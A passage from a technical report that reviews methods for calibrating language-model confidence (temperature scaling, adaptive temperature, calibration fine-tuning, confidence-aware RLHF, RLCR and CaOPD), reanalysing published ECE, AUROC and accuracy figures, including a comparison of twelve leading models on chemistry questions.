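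Instance alignment, which uses only the questions where both models were right or both were wrong, can have the opposite result for the same two models. If the stronger model correctly answers every question that the weaker one does, both are right on 60% of the test and both are wrong on 20%. Accuracy on these questions is 75%, so the stronger model has an ECE of 0.05 and the weaker one 0.15. A reversal under ACE therefore shows that a ranking depends on how researchers control for accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the model with the better raw score has worse confidence estimates.

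## Trials of calibration methods at fixed capability

Testing one model with and without a calibration method avoids the need for a baseline population, because the model's capability stays nearly the same. A trial of this kind is convincing if it passes four checks:

- *The same model with and without the method.* Everything else should be equal, including the amount of extra training, since training alone can change calibration.
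- *Accuracy on both sides.* If a method also raises accuracy, an overconfident model's ECE can fall with no change in its confidence.
- *Several model sizes.* A method that works on a 7-billion-parameter model may do nothing for a larger one.
- *Discrimination as well as calibration error.* Lowering every confidence by the same amount can cut ECE without helping anyone find the wrong answers.

### One temperature for every answer

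Temperature scaling never changes which answer the model ranks highest, so it always passes the accuracy check. It also takes very little compute, so a more elaborate method should at least outperform it.

A temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model, but newer tests of temperature scaling have had mixed results. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) used seven language-understanding datasets, with 1,000 test questions from each and 200 others for fitting. Temperature scaling lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average ECE from 0.152 to 0.074, but Qwen3 8B's only from 0.263 to 0.241. On one dataset where Llama was already well calibrated, it raised Llama's ECE from 0.028 to 0.058.

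Qwen3's ECE and Brier score were almost identical on most of the datasets, which happens when a model is nearly 100% confident in every answer. A high enough temperature lowers even extreme confidence, so the problem may be how the temperature was fitted rather than temperature scaling itself.

Temperature scaling can also change discrimination on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model assigns 60% to its answer on one question and splits the rest evenly among three other options. On another question, it assigns 58% to its answer and 42% to one other option. A temperature of 2 lowers the 60% answer to 41% but the 58% answer only to 54%, which reverses their order. Researchers should therefore report AUROC even for this simple method.

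Jawad and Caragea's own method, CaliDist, adjusts the confidence of each answer separately. It adds misleading hints to the prompt, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer, then measures how often the model switches answers and how much its average confidence shifts. A fitted curve converts these measurements into a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the original confidence. CaliDist keeps the original answer, so accuracy doesn't change.

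With one style of hint, average ECE fell to 0.044 for Llama and 0.038 for Qwen3. Qwen3's AUROC rose on all four datasets for which Jawad and Caragea report it, including from 0.61 to 0.71 on sorting questions by topic, so the method did more than shift average confidence. It did little for verbalized confidence in two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their average ECE changed by less than 0.01 and rose slightly with two of the three styles of hint. The method can't correct underconfidence because its factor never exceeds 1.

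Fitting a temperature requires questions on which the model's confidence varies. Such questions become harder to find as models improve, so Hager, Zeng and Andrews (*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, 2026) create uncertainty artificially.

### A temperature for each token

A model may be far too confident in a name or date but well calibrated on the grammar around it. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) corrects each token separately by adding a small network that predicts a temperature for it. The network has the same design as one layer of the language model and takes as input the model's last hidden state, the internal values from which the model computes its logits. The method divides all the logits for a token by the same temperature, so the most likely next token stays the same.

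Xie and colleagues train this network on general instructions and responses. If $q$ is the adjusted probability distribution, $y$ is the actual next token and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the loss is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\ln q_y & \text{if the model's top token is right,}\\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{V}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{V}\ln q_i & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

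The loss favours high confidence when the model is right and evenly spread probability when it is wrong. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance. Suppose the top token is right with frequency $a$, and the network could give it any probability and spread the rest evenly over a large vocabulary. The loss would then be lowest when the top token's probability is about

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,a}{(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,(1-a)}.$$

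This equals $a$ when $\alpha$ = 0.5. For a token that is right 70% of the time, the best probability would be 95% at $\alpha$ = 0.1 and 61% at $\alpha$ = 0.6. A temperature can't spread the remaining probability evenly, so the formula is only approximate, but it helps explain the results on MMLU. ECE was 0.197 at $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.125 at $\alpha$ = 0.5 and 0.113 at $\alpha$ = 0.6, but the last setting did worse on TriviaQA.

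On Llama 2 7B Chat, the adaptive method lowered ECE on MMLU from 0.298 to 0.125, while accuracy stayed at 47.4%. Ordinary temperature scaling lowered ECE only to 0.270, perhaps because Xie and colleagues fitted the temperature to instruction data rather than exam questions. The adaptive method learned from the same data and still worked on MMLU, but it doesn't always transfer as well. On TriviaQA, it lowered the ECE of Qwen 7B Chat only from 0.272 to 0.254.

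### The method compared with a larger model

Xie and colleagues also tested the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, so their results can be used to compare applying a calibration method with using a larger model. The table shows changes from the unadjusted 7-billion-parameter model, calculated for this report from their published values.

| Test | ECE change, one temperature at 7B | ECE change, adaptive temperature at 7B | ECE change, moving to 13B | Accuracy change, moving to 13B |
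|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.028 | −0.173 | −0.070 | +5.8 points |
| TriviaQA | −0.034 | −0.152 | −0.071 | +8.7 points |
| TruthfulQA | −0.015 | −0.310 | −0.023 | +4.6 points |

On every test, adaptive temperature scaling lowered ECE at least twice as much as moving to the larger model did. A single temperature lowered it less than the larger model did.

The larger model had a lower ECE mainly because it was more accurate. If both models are overconfident throughout, average confidence on MMLU equals accuracy plus ECE, which is 77% for the smaller model and 76% for the larger. On the other two tests, the larger model's average confidence would be slightly higher than the smaller model's. Adaptive temperature scaling lowered the smaller model's average confidence on MMLU to about 60% without changing its accuracy.

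The method also worked on the larger model, cutting its ECE on MMLU from 0.228 to 0.092, but two model sizes are too few to show a trend.

Its effect on discrimination is less clear because Xie and colleagues report the Brier score but not AUROC. Subtracting the squared ECE from the Brier score gives a rough estimate of the refinement term. For the smaller model, this estimate falls from 0.224 to 0.211 on MMLU but rises from 0.190 to 0.212 on TriviaQA. It also rises on TriviaQA for the larger model. Since accuracy is constant, the adjusted confidence probably separates right answers from wrong ones better on MMLU and worse on TriviaQA.

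### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

Xiao and colleagues take a preference-tuned model and train it further on multiple-choice questions, using cross-entropy on the correct letter. They call this calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), although the version they report has no explicit calibration term, because adding one made little difference.

A second version, regularized CFT (RCFT), also trains on the text of the questions, which raises accuracy much more. Its calibration term sorts questions into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and penalises the model if its confidence differs from that accuracy.

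The researchers trained on 3,000 questions from MMLU and two other datasets, then tested on 2,000 more from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data. Each cell below gives ECE on the 2,000 questions, then on ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 | 0.090 / 0.081 |
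| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 | 0.047 / 0.067 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 | 0.099 / 0.078 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 | 0.098 / 0.073 |

CFT raised accuracy on the familiar datasets by only 1 to 4 points, so most of the fall in ECE there must have come from changes in confidence. But on ARC-Challenge, Vicuna's accuracy rose by 9.4 points while its ECE fell by only 0.052, so higher accuracy alone could explain the drop in calibration error.

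Temperature scaling remains competitive with CFT. On ARC-Challenge, it did better than CFT for Vicuna and about equally well for Llama. Measured by a version of ECE that covers all answer options, it also beat CFT on the familiar datasets for all four models.

RCFT produces higher accuracy than CFT but somewhat worse calibration. It raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points on the familiar datasets but by only 2 to 8 points on ARC-Challenge. Llama's accuracy on the familiar datasets rose from 62% to 83%. If Llama was overconfident throughout before this training, its average confidence was already 82%. It may therefore have become accurate enough to match its earlier confidence without getting better at judging its answers.

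Xiao and colleagues explain the trade-off by defining a target model, the most accurate one with zero ECE, and arguing that a more accurate model can't be perfectly calibrated. But a better-than-chance model can reach zero ECE on its chosen answers by always giving them a probability equal to its overall accuracy. The trade-off therefore comes from how fine-tuning works in practice, not from a mathematical limit on calibration.

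In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained with only the calibration term. The model drifted towards random guessing, with near-zero ECE and 25% accuracy, so a trial must report accuracy too. They also checked that CFT did not ruin the models' chat responses. GPT-4 rated the CFT model's responses better than the original's in 46% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. They tested one size per family and did not measure AUROC.

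### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Preference training can also make a model overstate its confidence if the reward model favors confident answers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this by adding random confidence scores to responses that people had already compared. When the same response had a confidence score of 7 to 10 in one copy and 0 to 3 in another, reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even for responses that people had rejected.

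Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. One, PPO-M, trains the reward model further so it prefers high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The other, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during reinforcement learning. It removes the stated confidence $s$ from the response, gets a reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$:

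$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

High confidence is therefore rewarded more when an answer's reward is above average, and low confidence when it is below average. Neither method needs correct answers for training, but the model then learns to predict the reward model's scores, which may not reflect whether an answer is true.

The PPO-C formula also doesn't favour exact probabilities. If 70% of a model's answers to some type of question earn 1 point more than average, and the rest earn 1 point less, the average of $\hat r - \bar r$ is 0.4, so the expected adjustment is $0.8(s-0.5)$. This is highest at 100% confidence, not 70%. PPO-M has a similar weakness because it only compares high scores with low ones. Both methods give the model more reason to separate good answers from bad than to state accurate probabilities.

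In experiments with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on six datasets, ordinary RLHF raised ECE and lowered AUROC. Leng and colleagues report that both of their methods had lower ECE and higher AUROC than ordinary RLHF, with similar or better accuracy. When they kept the same requests for confidence but left the reward model uncorrected, calibration was worse than with either method, so practice in stating confidence doesn't explain the improvement.

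Compared with ordinary RLHF, PPO-M lowered Llama's ECE on GSM8K by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, the gain in accuracy accounts for 2.7 of the 6.4 points and lower stated confidence for the other 3.7. The experiments include only one model size from each family.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

When correct answers are available, developers can reward accurate confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a method called RLCR, in which a model reasons about a question, answers it and states a confidence $q$. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

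$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score for that answer. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best confidence is therefore $q = p$, which gives a reward of $p^2$, so the model also gets a higher reward for choosing an answer that is more likely to be right. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by choosing a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

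A logarithmic score could not replace the Brier score, even with the reward for correctness, because a model could sometimes earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn zero.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples to introduce uncertainty. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six datasets it had not been trained on.

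| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | New tasks: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correctness lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but the drop came from a 23-point rise in accuracy rather than from better confidence estimates. The new ECE is exactly one minus accuracy, so the model was as overconfident as it could be at that accuracy. On the new tasks, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose.

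On HotpotQA, RLCR had almost the same accuracy as the model rewarded only for correctness, but a much lower ECE and a higher AUROC, so it did more than lower average confidence. Its calibration transferred only partly to the new tasks. AUROC hardly fell, but ECE was seven times as high as on HotpotQA, though still lower than the other models'.

Damani and colleagues also trained on mathematics problems, where ECE was 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with RLCR. In one variant, the model first learned from 500 examples of written reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration but significantly lowered accuracy on other kinds of questions, possibly because the model forgot some of what it knew. All these trials used the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

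Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, applied RLCR to two other models, Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B, and tested them on chemistry questions and on tasks that require choosing the right software tool. In all four combinations of model and task, RLCR had a lower ECE than reinforcement learning for correctness alone, by 0.03 to 0.13, but its accuracy was 4 to 9 points lower. Damani and colleagues had found an accuracy loss of less than 1 point on HotpotQA.

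The new test confirms that RLCR lowers calibration error but suggests that it can reduce accuracy more than the original experiments showed. The different models and tasks could explain the discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues were also comparing RLCR with their own method, so they may have tuned RLCR less carefully than its inventors did.

### Learning from a teacher that has seen the solution

Zhang and colleagues' method changes *on-policy distillation*, a form of post-training in which the same model acts as student and teacher. The student is given only the question and writes an answer. The teacher is also given extra help, such as a worked solution, and assigns its own probabilities to the tokens of the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This improves the student's reasoning, but it also trains the student to express the near-certainty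 of a teacher that was given the solution.

In calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), the student answers each training question eight times, and an automatic checker counts the right answers. If six are right, 75% replaces the stated confidence in both the student's answer and the teacher's extra help. Training then proceeds as usual. With a single attempt, the target could only be 0% or 100%, and a model that learned those targets perfectly would state 100% in three quarters of its answers and 0% in the rest, instead of 75% in all of them.

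The table compares the original models with versions trained on worked solutions, using standard distillation or CaOPD:

| Model and test | Version | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, chemistry | Original | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.587 |
| | Standard | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 |
| | CaOPD | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.266 |
| Qwen3 8B, tool use | Original | 64.7% | 97.1% | 0.324 |
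| | Standard | 67.6% | 99.6% | 0.321 |
| | CaOPD | 70.6% | 69.9% | 0.228 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | Original | 33.8% | 83.1% | 0.492 |
| | Standard | 45.2% | 88.2% | 0.429 |
| | CaOPD | 44.8% | 52.9% | 0.176 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | Original | 54.4% | 91.1% | 0.367 |
| | Standard | 67.6% | 98.1% | 0.304 |
| | CaOPD | 72.1% | 89.1% | 0.177 |

Standard distillation raised average confidence in all four cases, but accuracy rose even more, so ECE fell. Zhang and colleagues write that standard distillation makes overconfidence worse, but judged by ECE alone, it would appear to improve calibration slightly.

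CaOPD lowered ECE much further, with little loss of accuracy in any of the cases. But for Qwen3 on tool use, ECE was still 0.228 even though average confidence was within 1 point of accuracy. The model was overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others, and these errors canceled out in the average. Small test sets may also have raised ECE. The accuracies in the table are all consistent with 210 chemistry questions and only 68 tool-use tasks. With 68 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE above 0.1.

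Zhang and colleagues measure discrimination as the chance that a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike AUROC, this score gives no credit for ties. For Qwen3 on tool use, it rose from 0.085 under standard distillation to 0.555 under CaOPD. Random confidences without ties would score 0.5, so much of that rise could come from breaking ties, and AUROC would be a fairer comparison.

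### CaOPD on new tasks and at other sizes

The method has limits when a model is trained on one task and tested on the other. When Qwen3 was trained on tool use and tested on chemistry, its ECE was 0.358 with CaOPD and 0.599 with standard distillation, but the ranking score was almost the same, at 0.348 and 0.353. CaOPD had lowered the average confidence from 96% to 33% without making it more useful for finding mistakes.

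When Qwen3 was trained on chemistry and tested on tool use, its average confidence remained at 95%, although only 65% of its answers were right. Its ECE was 0.307, compared with 0.329 after standard distillation and 0.324 before any training. These results give limited support to Zhang and colleagues' claim that the method teaches a general skill of judging one's own ability.

Zhang and colleagues tested CaOPD on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the broadest test across sizes of any method discussed here. Average confidence was close to 100% at every size after standard distillation, but rose and fell with the models' accuracy after CaOPD. CaOPD also produced better Brier and ranking scores than standard distillation. As with Shen's models, a reader looking only at ECE could easily miss the near-certainty that standard distillation produced.

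### Twelve leading models on the chemistry test

Zhang and colleagues also compare the average stated confidence of twelve leading models with their accuracy on the chemistry questions. For most of the models, confidence far exceeds accuracy. The paper calls this a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", meaning that greater capability does not eliminate overconfidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score |
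|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.027 | 0.090 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.154 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 87.4% | 0.155 | 0.201 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 99.7% | 0.278 | 0.276 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 71.4% | 92.9% | 0.214 | 0.237 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 60.8% | 0.106 | 0.173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.9% | 98.9% | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 98.4% | 0.365 | 0.364 |
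| Kimi K2.5 | 60.0% | 97.9% | 0.379 | 0.380 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 100.0% | 0.424 | 0.424 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 56.7% | 100.0% | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 47.6% | 97.4% | 0.498 | 0.495 |

The numbers don't fit that name well, because the more accurate models were much better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and ECE is about −0.87). If every model had the same confidence, ECE would fall by 1 point for each extra point of accuracy. The line fitted to these models falls by about 1.4 points because some of the more accurate models also stated lower confidence.

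The four Gemini models show the pattern that Zhang and colleagues describe. Their average confidence stayed between 98% and 100%, and ECE fell from 0.424 to 0.278 only because accuracy rose from 58% to 72%.

Calibration varies widely among models from different developers, even at the same accuracy. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both answered about 63% of the questions correctly, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.106 and 0.360. Among the four models with 71% to 73% accuracy, ECE ranged from 0.080 to 0.278. Differences in training recipe might explain these gaps, but capability can't.

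The Brier scores suggest that the best-calibrated models were not stating their average accuracy every time. Doing so would have given Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.136 and GPT-5.4 a score of 0.198, but they scored 0.090 and 0.154. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.276, which was worse than the 0.202 it would have scored by always stating its average accuracy of 72%.
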